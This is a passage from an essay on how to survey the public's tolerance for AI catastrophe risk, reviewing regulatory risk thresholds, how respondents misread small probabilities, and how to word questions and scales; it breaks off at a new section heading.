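# Measuring how much catastrophe risk the public will accept when respondents struggle with probabilities

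## What a catastrophe tolerance is, and who asks for one

A catastrophe tolerance is the highest probability of a specified catastrophe, over a specified period, that a person would accept in return for specified benefits. Someone who would let an AI programme go ahead at a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but not at 1 in 1,000, has a tolerance between those two figures. Survey researchers ask the public for such figures because a rule that caps risk has to specify a number, and there is no agreed number for advanced AI.

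Older industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Both examples come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an early proposal to use such limits for AI. In that paper, a risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood of harm of a given severity, such as a certain number of deaths. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for a biological weapon, but don't specify the chance of harm.

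### Who sets the number

Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to define risk thresholds and use them mainly to set capability thresholds, since estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They thought regulators had the most legitimacy to choose the level of acceptable risk. It is less clear how regulators should choose it. Some regulators have looked at the risks people already take in everyday activities such as driving, an approach based on what economists call revealed preferences. Most seem to have copied a figure from another industry or country. A few, chiefly in shipping, have systematically weighed harms against benefits.

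Copying existing limits works tolerably well for the risk to a single person, where many regulators have converged on 1 in a million a year. It works badly for accidents that kill many people at once. The acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year down to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and jurisdiction. An AI regulator would therefore be choosing among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000, even for a disaster far smaller than extinction. Cost-benefit analysis is also hard to apply to AI. The shipping regulators estimated benefits from company revenue, but much of what people hope to get from AI, such as basic scientific advances, may never appear as revenue.

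None of these methods requires asking anyone what they would accept. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put 98 statements to experts in the autumn of 2024. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. On a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), they rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (-1.43) and favoured panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They mildly supported input from the public (0.66), but less than input from academic institutions (1.43) or AI companies (1.12). As ways to justify a risk threshold, expert opinion, other industries' figures and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, and revealed preferences scored -0.02. The questionnaire had no statement about asking people directly for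 a number.

Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask people how likely a catastrophe is, but a weaker reason not to ask what probability of catastrophe they would accept, because that depends on their values and not on knowing how models work. They do need to understand the probability in the question, which turns out to be a harder problem than their lack of technical knowledge.

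The OECD ran a public consultation alongside the survey, and the consultation didn't ask for a number either. Its six open questions covered useful publications, compute thresholds, other kinds of threshold and what to require of systems that exceed them. Forty-five people took part through a policy website, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. So even if the consultation had asked about acceptable risk, the OECD would have learned little about the general public from the answers.

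The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, requires developers who sign up to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk (Measure 4.1). For the main risks, these criteria are measurable tiers of model capability, to which the developer adds a safety margin. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4), but the Code sets no figure to compare the estimate with. It mentions surveys of lay people only in Measure 3.1, as one way to gather background information, for example about a model's effects on vulnerable groups. Signatories must describe whether outside input influences their decision to proceed, but could meet this requirement by stating that it does not. Following the Code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains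 that developers may show compliance with the underlying law by other means.

Developers' own documents are thinner still on this point. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. None documented how it had arrived at a tolerance, and nearly all scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input. A few had written down half of the pair. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars; xAI named more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion. Neither company gave the probability of such an event that it would accept. (These scores cover what companies had put in writing by late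 2025, and a company may do more than it writes down.)

Academic researchers have begun to collect public views. According to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), 94% of 933 Australians expect AI systems to match or beat the safety standards of commercial aviation.

### The parts of a tolerance

The survey question "What chance of an AI catastrophe would you accept?" leaves out at least six details: the event, its severity, the time period, who is exposed, the benefits, and what happens if the respondent says no. Respondents have to fill in these details themselves, and two people with the same values can fill them in differently.

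The more broadly a catastrophe is defined, the larger the tolerance for it should be. US rules for rocket launches, as Koessler and colleagues recount, once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the sum of the old limits. Similarly, a respondent who pictures only an AI system escaping control should give a lower figure than one who also counts engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids, even if they agree about everything else.

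Severity needs a definition because "catastrophe" can mean a hundred deaths or human extinction. The exposed group needs one too. US nuclear regulators apply one limit to individuals within a mile of a plant and another to the population within 50 miles. Harm from AI could occur anywhere, so respondents need to know whether the people at risk include their own family, the whole world or future generations. The period can be a flight-hour, a reactor-year or a lifetime, and changing it changes the right answer by a calculable amount.

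Survey designers most easily forget to specify what happens if respondents refuse the offer. The size of the benefit depends on this alternative, since refusing could mean that the technology never arrives, that it arrives ten years later with better safeguards, or that a competitor builds it anyway. A person might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk for a cancer cure that would otherwise never exist and refuse 1 in 100,000 if refusal only meant waiting five years. The competitor case is especially difficult. If respondents take the danger from other developers as given, they are judging only the risk that one more developer adds, and Koessler and colleagues point out that every developer could then use the others' recklessness to justify its own. The question has to make clear whether it concerns the total risk or only the added risk.

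A tolerance also differs from a likelihood estimate, which is a person's belief about how probable the catastrophe is. Someone might think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century but accept only a 0.01% chance. Their likelihood estimate is a thousand times their tolerance, so they'd want development stopped or made far safer. Reporting that they accept a 10% risk would wrongly imply that they're content for development to continue as it is.

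Most of the well-known figures about AI catastrophe are likelihood estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports two sets, obtained with similar wording. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% (mean 16.2%) that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave a mean of 50.5%. Neither result measures what risk the respondents would accept. A regulator needs to compare an estimate of the risk, ideally from the best available analysis, with a limit, which the public's tolerance might help set.

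### A simple formula and its limits

If a person values outcomes on a single scale and cares only about the average result, the parts above determine the tolerance. Let $B$ be the value of the benefits if no catastrophe happens and $L$ the size of the loss if it does, both measured against refusing the offer. With probability $p$ of catastrophe, the person accepts when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

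$$(1-p)B > pL$$

Moving the terms with $p$ to one side gives $B > p(B+L)$, so the highest acceptable probability is

$$p^* = \frac{B}{B+L}$$

Suppose the catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as the benefits are good, so that $L = 999B$. Then $p^* = B/1000B$, or 1 in 1,000. (The derivation assumes that a catastrophe wipes out the benefits. If people enjoy them first, the condition becomes $B > pL$ and the answer 1 in 999, a difference no survey will detect.)

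The formula is more useful in reverse, to infer how a respondent weighs the loss against the benefit. A stated threshold of $p$ implies a ratio of loss to benefit of $(1-p)/p$. Accepting 5% implies that the catastrophe is only 19 times as bad as the benefits are good, while accepting 1 in 10,000 implies that it is 9,999 times as bad. If the event is human extinction and the benefit is somewhat faster economic growth, a ratio of 19 is hard to believe, and the researcher has reason to suspect that the respondent misread the question or was answering a different one. For rare events, the formula also predicts that if the loss becomes ten times larger and the benefits stay the same, the tolerance should fall about tenfold.

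People can have good reasons to depart from this. Someone may think that nobody has the right to impose a risk of death on others without their consent, whatever the benefits. Relatedly, Koessler and colleagues see risk thresholds in general as based more on utility than on rights. Someone else may object that shareholders get the gains while everyone bears the danger. US oil and gas facilities already face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, a rule that comparing totals would not produce by itself.

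Aversion to ruin may also lead a person to want a larger margin of safety than the average result would justify, because a society can't recover from this loss as it could from an ordinary one. An economist can always account for such concerns by increasing $L$, but then the formula no longer predicts anything. I would treat $p^*$ as a check on whether an answer is coherent, not as the correct answer that every respondent should give.

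Converting between periods takes one more step. If the probability of catastrophe is $p$ in each year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 0.75% over 75 years, and a risk of 1% over 75 years comes to about 1 in 7,500 a year. Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years is close enough for small risks, but the result is much too high for large ones. A risk of 5% a year comes to 64% over 20 years, while multiplying gives 100%.

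The risk from AI may not be spread evenly over time, since much of it could come from a few decisions to train or release a particular system, so a constant yearly rate could misdescribe it. The benefits also have to match the period. If they arrive every year, a person who accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 for one year's worth should accept roughly 75 times that for 75 years' worth. If they are a single benefit, such as one cure, a longer period brings no more of it, and the person's limit for the whole period should stay the same.

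### Whether the threshold exists before anyone asks

All of this assumes that people already have a tolerance, which a survey then measures. Standard economic theory makes the same assumption. In that theory, people can rank any two outcomes, and their ranking exists before anyone asks about it and stays the same however the question presents the outcomes. Regulators who infer acceptable risk from the way people drive also rely on this idea.

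Psychologists have doubted for decades that people hold ready-made values for a survey to measure. In a 1991 article, "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?", Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions, from the view that people have articulated values ready for any question to the view that they have only a few basic values and must work out on the spot what those imply for an unfamiliar question. Paul Slovic's "The construction of preference" (1995) drew on experiments in which people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, then put a higher price on the unlikely one. A single fixed ranking can't produce both answers, except by mistake. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the method of asking helps shape it.

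Economists can reply that these are mistakes, and that people discover what they want through practice and by experiencing the consequences. This argument has some force for groceries but very little for a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction, which nobody has ever bought, sold or learned from. Still, the doubt applies more to the number people give than to the values behind it. Most people surely already think that extinction is far worse than a billion-dollar loss and that a smaller chance of extinction is better than a larger one. But they probably haven't settled whether the acceptable chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

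What it means to "recover" a public threshold depends on how settled people's preferences are. If preferences are stable, each person has a true threshold, and the threshold they state is that figure distorted by the question's format and by noise, meaning variation unrelated to what they would accept. When percentages and frequencies yield different answers, at least one is wrong, and a researcher can try to estimate the distortion and remove it. If people have only basic values, the researcher can recover the underlying trade-off, roughly the ratio of $L$ to $B$, and work with the respondent to derive a threshold from it. If people construct even their basic values when asked, there is no earlier threshold to find. The survey then helps people form one, and its quality depends on how well it does so. Averaging across two formats would combine two separately formed thresholds, and the result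 would be no closer to the truth than either.

A researcher can do useful work without settling whether people already have a threshold or form one when asked. The researcher can look for a considered threshold, meaning a stated threshold that reflects the probability, severity and benefits in the question and that survives rewording, repetition and reflection. A stable preference should pass those tests once the noise is under control, and a carefully constructed one may pass them too. The disagreement matters when an answer fails, because the two views imply different remedies. Suppose a respondent types 1% on Monday and 0.001% on Friday. On the economists' view, the respondent has a threshold but both answers are noisy, and the remedy is to ask again and average. On Slovic's view, the respondent hasn't formed a threshold yet, so repeating the question won't help, and the interviewer has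 to go back over the stakes and give them a chance to think.

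## How respondents misread or ignore probabilities

Since the early 1990s, large surveys have asked people for probabilities, mostly about their own lives, such as the chance that they will live to 75, lose their job or catch flu. These questions ask how likely an event is, so they can't show directly how people answer when asked how much risk they would tolerate. But both kinds of question use the same scale from 0% to 100%, and a respondent who types 50% for flu because they have no better idea will probably do the same for extinction.

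### "Fifty-fifty" as an answer

In several surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many respondents gave a probability of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to how the surveys collected answers. When respondents had to produce a number unaided, some wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. The excess vanished when the scale showed explicit options.

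In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) ran a much larger comparison, asking 5,366 Dutch adults 18 questions about the weather, their health and their chance of dying. A random third of them typed a percentage, and another third clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%. Of the typed answers, 13% were 50, 13% were 0 and 5% were 100. Only 3% of the clicks were at exactly 50, but much of that drop occurred because the line recorded clicks to two decimal places. After rounding to whole numbers, 9% of the clicks were at 50, so the line reduced the share of fifties by about a third.

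The line may also hide respondents' ignorance without reducing it. Someone who would have typed 50 for "no idea" has to click somewhere, and earlier comparisons suggested that such people click almost anywhere. The Dutch results partly ease this concern. If the line had only added random clicks, clicked answers should have predicted behaviour worse than typed ones, but they predicted it about as well, and sometimes better. For example, people who gave a higher chance of catching flu without a flu shot were more likely to have had one, with a correlation of 0.28 for typed answers and 0.41 for clicks.

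In existing data, answers of 50 that don't really mean 50% show up as a spike, with far more answers at 50 than at 40 or 60. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) proposed two corrections in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*. Both estimate how many fifties a printed scale would have produced and spread the excess over the other answers. This corrects the overall distribution but can't identify which respondents really meant 50%.

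A follow-up question can help show when an answer of 50% means "I don't know". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chance of living or dying over the next ten years and then say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Answers from people who said they didn't know were also more weakly related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, which ought to predict survival.

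Deleting all the fifties (answers of 50%) would be a mistake, because it would remove some informative answers and leave in many uninformative ones. In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2017) checked Americans' answers about stock returns for consistency. Respondents gave the lowest and highest value that an investment might reach in a year, then the chance that it would exceed a certain amount. Gouret counted the second answer as uninformative if it clashed badly with the first. At least 65% of the fifties were uninformative, but other answers made up at least 30% of all the uninformative ones.

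Respondents who answer 50% because they have no idea can distort the mean in a survey of risk tolerance, even if they are few. Suppose 13% of respondents do this and everyone else would accept 0.1%. The mean is then 6.6%, 66 times what the other 87% said, while the median stays at 0.1%. Someone who really would accept a 50% chance of extinction must also think extinction is no worse than the benefits are good, which hardly anyone can believe.

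### Round numbers and the missing small ones

Most people give percentages in multiples of five. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examined twelve years of answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. In those answers, other numbers were rare and mostly near the ends of the scale. About half the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. Many people therefore seem to understand that the gap between 1% and 4% matters more than the gap between 51% and 54%. But the survey's scale invited answers to the nearest 1%, which is far too coarse for the risk levels that regulators write into rules.

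People may round probabilities for reasons other than uncertainty. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, studied German households that had assigned probabilities to different rates of inflation. Of these, 92% had used only multiples of five. When asked why, 41% said the round numbers were what they actually expected, 24% said they had wanted to simplify, and 14% said they had been uncertain. The forecasts of those who said they had been uncertain weren't noticeably more spread out than anyone else's. Surveyors therefore shouldn't treat every round number as a sign of uncertainty, and many people may have no more precise number in mind.

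Rounding 32% to 30% does no harm, but rounding near zero can change an answer by a factor of a hundred. A respondent whose tolerance is 1 in 10,000 has to enter 0.01%. If they use only whole numbers, they can enter 0%, which rejects all risk, or 1%, which accepts a hundred times more risk than they meant. If they enter 1%, the formula for inferring how they weigh the loss against the benefit gives a ratio of 99 instead of 9,999.

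Few people type decimals unprompted. Only two of the roughly 1,800 Dutch respondents who typed their answers used a decimal for the chance of a very cloudy day (.75% and 99.9%). Bruine de Bruin and Carman found hardly any decimals on the other questions either, including one about the chance of catching flu and dying of it that winter. On average, people put that chance at 11.8% without a flu shot, although seasonal flu kills far fewer than one person in a hundred. They put the chance of catching flu at 31.3%, so the two averages imply that more than a third of people who catch flu die of it. Nearly half of the typed answers about dying were exactly 0, 50 or 100.

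Some respondents who answer 0% mean a small probability rather than zero. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) asked people about swine flu, and gave everyone who answered between 0% and 1% a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people then chose zero, and the revised answers better predicted attitudes and behaviour. Random choices among the finer options should have made the predictions worse. In a survey without such a follow-up, many answers at 0% and 1% with none between them suggest that the scale was too coarse to record small probabilities.

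### A distribution to practise on

In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjustment to match the US population, the mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%. An estimated 13% of US adults would answer exactly zero. These answers estimate likelihood and don't measure how much risk people would accept.

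The mean is almost twice the median because a minority gave very high figures. The peak at 1% is consistent with many people rounding their answers to express "very unlikely, but possible". Because 1 is the smallest whole number above zero, respondents could have used it to mean 1 in 100 or one in a million, and we can't tell which from the distribution.

The upper half is harder to interpret. Perhaps 15% is a sincere forecast, since AI researchers surveyed in the same year gave similarly lopsided answers and presumably understand percentages. But an earlier Rethink Priorities survey used a scale of words, and an estimated 66% of US adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". If they had all meant a percent or two, the June median would have been that low. The surveys differed in more than the scale, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of the scale. Still, a sudden change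 of opinion seems unlikely, since answers to a question about worry barely moved between April and June. More probably, many people who would choose the words "not at all likely" will also type 10% or 20% in a box that accepts any number up to 100. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not grasp what different percentages imply, and that answers could depend heavily on the question's format.

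The share of respondents who rule out the risk entirely seems to depend less on the format. When the polling firm YouGov gave 1,000 US adult citizens a verbal scale in April 2023, 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race, close to the 13% who later typed zero. But 44% called it at least somewhat likely, which is hard to reconcile with the 66% who said "not at all likely" on a different verbal scale that spring.

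The same poll contains a sign of incoherence that surveyors can look for in other polls. Early on, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later, 66% said the same about nuclear weapons causing it. Extinction by nuclear weapons can't be more probable than extinction from any cause. Concern isn't a probability, and hearing a specific cause may have reminded people of something they had overlooked. Even so, naming a cause moved the answers by more than 20 percentage points without adding information about its likelihood.

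Averages from later surveys can also hide how the answers were distributed. For example, the mean of 50.5% from the audience at the Harvard event could come from many people typing 50 or from a split between the very worried and the unworried. For this reason, Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole distribution.

### Dread and severity

A respondent can read a probability correctly and still not use it. In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the worst case and pay little attention to how likely it is.

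In the best-known experiment, reported in "Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks" (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. For the money, the typical payment rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at 99%, roughly as it should. For the shock, it rose from $7 to only $10, although the chance was 99 times larger. Emotion may explain only part of this difference, because students can calculate 1% of $20 but have no dollar figure to start from for a shock. Either explanation would apply to a survey about extinction, which is both dreadful and impossible to price.

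Probability neglect is easy to miss when respondents type their own threshold, because everyone has to enter a number, and any number can look like evidence that they considered the probability. It shows up when researchers give different respondents different odds. If about the same share accept a catastrophe risk of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the probability isn't affecting their decisions. Respondents may be neglecting the odds, or many may think it is wrong to impose any such risk on others, so researchers still have to find out the reason.

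Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018), in *Too Worried to Judge*, studied medical decisions in which the more dreaded condition was the less likely one. They gave 143 psychology students the rates of breast cancer in women over 50 (4 in 100) and of high blood pressure in women over 40 (20 in 100). The students then judged how likely a friend was to have each condition and whether they would recommend a preventive measure, which was a mammogram for cancer and a low-salt diet for blood pressure. On a scale from 1 to 8, they rated cancer as less likely (2.64 against 3.50), so they had understood which condition was more common. But they recommended the mammogram much more strongly than the diet (7.34 against 5.60).

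That alone is not a mistake, because a smaller chance of something much worse can justify more effort, and a mammogram is a different kind of burden from a diet. The statistical models provide stronger evidence of a mistake. The students' recommendations about blood pressure depended on how likely and how severe they thought the condition was. For cancer, severity and worry explained the recommendations best, and probability dropped out of the model. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone recommended the mammogram, which left little variation for probability to explain.

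The severity of an outcome can also change how probable people think it is. Colomé and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Adam Harris and co-workers, in which people gave higher estimates at every level of probability when the consequences were more severe. Harris proposed that people raise their estimates to be safe, because underestimating a severe danger does more harm than overestimating it. On this account, they should do so only when a decision depends on the estimate, as it does in a tolerance question.

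A surveyor who compares one group's tolerance for a risk of a thousand deaths with another's for a risk of extinction could therefore misread the result. Tolerance should be lower for extinction because extinction is worse, but some of the drop may come from people treating "1 in 10,000" as a larger chance when the outcome is extinction. The surveyor can check this by asking both groups afterwards how large a 1 in 10,000 chance seems to them. If the group that read about extinction rates the same odds as larger, its members are partly overestimating the probability.

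### Small risks over many years

People who judge a small risk one year, or one trip, at a time can miss how it adds up. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told one group that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and another that the chance over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips was about 1 in 100. The two figures describe nearly the same risk, but 39% of those given the lifetime figure expected to wear a seat belt more often, compared with 10% of those given the single-trip figure.

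The Dutch survey allows a more exact check because it asked the same people about two periods. Respondents who typed their answers put their chance of getting heart disease at 14.5% over five years and 17.7% over ten, on average. If the risk were the same in both five-year periods, the ten-year average should have been about 24%, allowing for how much the answers varied. It should have been even higher because heart disease becomes more common with age. For dying from any cause, the averages were 24.0% over ten years and 37.4% over twenty, close to the 37% that a constant risk implies. Death rates also rise with age, so the twenty-year answer is still somewhat low, but it is much more accurate than the ten-year answer for heart disease. Perhaps respondents have a rough idea of how long people live but no similar sense of heart disease risk.

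Respondents may ignore the period a probability covers. A surveyor can test for this by asking one random group what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept per year and another what risk they would accept per century. If the typical answer is 1% in both groups, people have ignored the period and picked a number that sounds small. Taken at face value, the first group's answer would mean accepting a 63% risk per century, compared with 1% for the second group.

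### Giving a small probability extra weight

All the failures above involve a probability that the respondent misstated, misunderstood or left out. But respondents who understand the probabilities can also arrive at a threshold that differs from the one the expected-value formula gives. A person may know exactly what a 1 in 1,000 chance means and still give it more than a thousandth of the weight they give a certainty.

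Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this pattern in 1992 as part of cumulative prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In their model, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight $w(p)$ instead of by its probability $p$:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^g}{\left(p^g + (1-p)^g\right)^{1/g}}$$

The number $g$ sets how strongly the weights depart from the probabilities. At $g = 1$ they are equal. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated $g = 0.69$, which gives small probabilities extra weight and moderate to large ones too little:

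| Stated probability of the loss | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.0% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84% | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0072% | 72 |

This weighting can greatly change how much risk a person will accept. Take again the person for whom the catastrophe is 999 times as bad as the benefits are good. Judging by expected value, they should accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. If they weight the probability of catastrophe as in the table and treat the benefits as practically certain, they will accept only up to roughly 1 in 22,000, where $w(p)$ is about 0.001. A researcher who ignored weighting would conclude from that answer that the person thinks the catastrophe is 22,000 times as bad as the benefits are good.

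Probability weighting also produces different responses from probability neglect. For small probabilities $w(p)$ is close to $p^g$, so a tenfold drop in probability cuts the weight about fivefold. People who weight probabilities this way still become more willing to accept a risk as its probability falls, whereas people who neglect probability don't. If the loss becomes ten times larger, the highest probability they will accept should fall about 28-fold, compared with the tenfold drop that expected value predicts.

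It is better to publish the threshold respondents gave than to "correct" it by inverting the weighting function and reporting 1 in 1,000, because economists and philosophers disagree about whether the weighting is a mistake. Economists who regard expected utility as the standard of rational choice argue that it is, since decision weights can lead a person to reverse their choice between two gambles when both change in the same way. A regulator who follows the weights may also spend money on a remote danger when the same money would have saved more lives elsewhere. But other philosophers and economists think a rational person may give the worst possible outcome more weight than it gets in the average. Moving from no chance of extinction to some chance may matter in itself, and living under the threat harms people even if the disaster never comes. Researchers who remove the weighting take one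 side of this dispute and report the result as the public's view. They should instead report the original threshold and let the regulator argue openly for a different one.

Tversky and Kahneman inferred the weights from choices, and choices alone can't separate attitude from misperception. A person who reads 1 in 1,000 as about 1 in 120 and then follows expected value will choose just like someone who reads it correctly and gives it eight times its weight, though only the first has made a mistake. To tell them apart, the surveyor has to test understanding separately, for instance by asking which of two risks is larger and by how much. If a respondent passes and still gives a strict threshold, the surveyor should accept it.

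The function is also unreliable at the probabilities that matter most here. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students over gambles worth a few hundred dollars, with no probability below 1%. The last row of the table therefore extends the curve to a probability 10,000 times smaller than any the students saw, and to a different kind of loss. Other curves fit the tested range about as well but give different weights below it. Drazen Prelec's 1998 formula, $w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^a}$, with $a = 0.77$, gives nearly the same weights as Tversky and Kahneman's function at 1% and 50%, but a weight of about 0.05% at one in a million, seven times the figure in the table.

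Kahneman and Tversky cautioned in 1979 that people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to give them too much weight. A survey about a one-in-a-million catastrophe could include both kinds of people, in which case the average weight respondents give to that probability would not describe either group.

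## Writing the question and choosing the response task

A question about catastrophe tolerance should specify every part of the trade except the probability, because later analysis can't separate differences in what respondents imagined from real disagreement about risk. The table compares a vague question with a corrected version.

| Part of the trade | Vague question | Repaired question |
|---|---|---|
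| Event and severity | "an AI catastrophe" | "An accident with a new AI system kills at least 800 million people, about one in ten of everyone alive." |
| People exposed | Not stated | "People in every country are equally at risk, including you and your family." |
| Period | Not stated | "The accident could happen at any time in the next 20 years. After that, the danger is over." |
| Benefit | Not stated | "Within the same 20 years, the system provides cures for most cancers." |
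| Alternative | Not stated | "If you say no, nobody builds a system like it, and cancer treatment improves at today's pace." |
| Request | "What chance would you accept?" | "The chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000. Should the system go ahead?" |

Health researchers already write questions this way. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, participants imagined that they had joint pain and that tests showed a 60% chance of developing arthritis within two years. The study varied only the risks of the treatment, which would cut that chance to 20% if taken for a year. Participants who refused it kept the 60% chance but avoided any side effects.

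The repaired question presents the cancer cures as certain. Real benefits are uncertain, but offering "a good chance of a cure" would add a second probability when respondents already struggle with one. The question also assumes that no competitor would build the system anyway. A surveyor who finds that unrealistic can ask about added risk, but then has to state the existing risk. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, did this in a survey about devices for treating narrowed arteries. They asked how large an increase people would accept in the risk of dying within five years, from a baseline of 8%.

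For a regulator, "Should the system go ahead?" is better wording than "Would you accept this?", because respondents can take the second as a question about personal risk rather than policy. All this detail makes the question longer and the answer narrower. Knowing how much risk of this accident people would tolerate in return for these cures tells us little about how much risk of extinction they would tolerate in return for economic growth.

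### Typed numbers and scales

The advantage of an open box for a number is that it doesn't suggest an answer. Its weaknesses are the fifties and whole numbers described above, which are worst among the people who find numbers hardest. In the Dutch survey by Bruine de Bruin and Carman, respondents who scored below the median on a numeracy test were nine percentage points more likely than the rest to type 0, 50 or 100. The gap nearly vanished when respondents clicked on a line instead.

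Asking people to complete "1 in ___" came last on every criterion when Steven Woloshin and colleagues compared it with three other scales in 2000, even though it seems to avoid decimals. The answers agreed least with people's rankings of the same risks, were the least stable two weeks later, and were more often missing or wrong.

A linear slider from 0% to 100% is far too coarse for measuring tolerance, although it is easy to use and Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend it for likelihood questions. On a slider 500 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.2 percentage points, so the smallest answer above zero is 1 in 500. An answer of 1 in 10,000 would lie a twentieth of a pixel from zero.

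A list of ranges spares people from producing a number, but the lowest range can limit how small a risk they can report. In 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, which published the results in 2019. The survey, whose questionnaire is in GovAI's *Appendix B*, asked how likely various global risks were to happen within ten years and offered seven ranges, from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%". The researchers coded each range as a single number, so every answer of "less than 5%" was recorded as 2.5%.

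The floor had little effect there. Of the 573 people who got the item about harmful consequences of AI, 11% chose the lowest range. The average among those who gave a likelihood was 43.8%, and coding the lowest range as zero would only reduce it to 43.5%. On a tolerance question, though, the same floor could determine the result. If every American would accept at most one in a million, the survey average would still be 2.5%, at least 25,000 times too high.

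Researchers still use these ranges. The 2026 Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the same seven ranges with the same codes, and labelled the lowest "very unlikely or impossible". That option combines people who rule out extinction with people who put it at 4%. The paper acknowledges that a move of one range could mean a change of 5 percentage points near the ends or 20 in the middle. Both surveys asked about likelihood, and anyone who uses the format to measure tolerance needs to add options at the low end.

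A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold step the same length, so 1 in 10,000 is as easy to select as 1 in 10. It can't include zero, which needs a separate box. It also makes uninformed answers harder to detect. A respondent who has no idea and clicks the middle of a linear scale gives an answer of 50%, which an analyst will notice. On a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million, the middle is about 1 in 32,000, which looks like a considered answer.

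Woloshin and colleagues used a scale that ran evenly from 0% to 100%, with a drawing of a magnifying glass that enlarged the part below 1% on a logarithmic scale. The typical estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was 1 in 100,000 on this scale and 1 in 100 on an ordinary one, so people used the enlarged part.

The magnifying glass may also push answers down. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, found that the magnifier lowered estimates for common events too, including heart attack and stroke among patients with high blood pressure. In their first experiment, the difference between the scales disappeared when the researchers told students the actual risks. Tolerance questions don't allow this correction, because they have no correct answer to give respondents. Mixing two kinds of spacing can also mislead. IMI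 PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale* warns that a drop from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 may look the same as a drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, although the first prevents ten times as many cases.

A web survey can show the linear scale first and open a finer one only for people who answer 1% or less, as in the swine flu study. This leaves higher answers unaffected, but it can't help a respondent who has already clicked on 5% to mean "very small". The finer scale also has to go low enough. One version of the Dutch survey enlarged half a percentage point on either side of the first click, but it recorded percentages to only two decimal places, so it couldn't register anything between zero and 1 in 10,000.

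### Accepting or rejecting a stated risk

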